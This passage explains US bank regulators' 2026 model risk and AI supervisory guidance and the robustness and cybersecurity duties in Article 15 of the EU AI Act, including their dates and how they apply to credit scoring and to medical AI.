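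The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

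The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which can take actions such as making a payment. The OCC covered both in November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence and does not mean that the systems outperform people. The OCC suggests that controls should depend on the harm a system could do if it failed or someone misused it, regardless of how technically sophisticated it is.

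The OCC's framework lists prompt injection, poisoning and model copying as threats, and covers how a bank would suspend a system and compensate customers, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The framework creates no new requirements. A bank that uses a language model to read payslips and a statistical model to score applicants has two optional documents to consult, and the one that discusses attacks applies mainly to the language model. The bank has to decide for itself how much gaming of the mortgage rule to test for and tolerate.

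### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will legally require high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, developers will have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained models, and inputs designed to make the model err. If a system keeps learning after release, they will also have to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its later training.

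According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services such as credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The 2027 date covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, which would include a heart-attack score that a life insurer uses to set premiums. The 2028 date covers medical devices such as a mole classifier. The Act's credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a lender's forgery detector may be exempt from duties that apply to its mortgage rule.

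Article 15 applies less clearly to ordinary gaming. It requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities. An intruder who alters scans fits that description, but a borrower who overstates his income may not, because he is filling in a form that the lender gave him. The general duty to stay accurate might still apply if enough borrowers overstated their incomes.

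The Act also leaves open what level of accuracy or resistance is "appropriate". European standards bodies are writing standards to help define this, and a company that follows the published versions will be presumed to comply with the duties they cover, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Until the standards are published, a lender or manufacturer has to choose its own tests and be able to justify them to a regulator.
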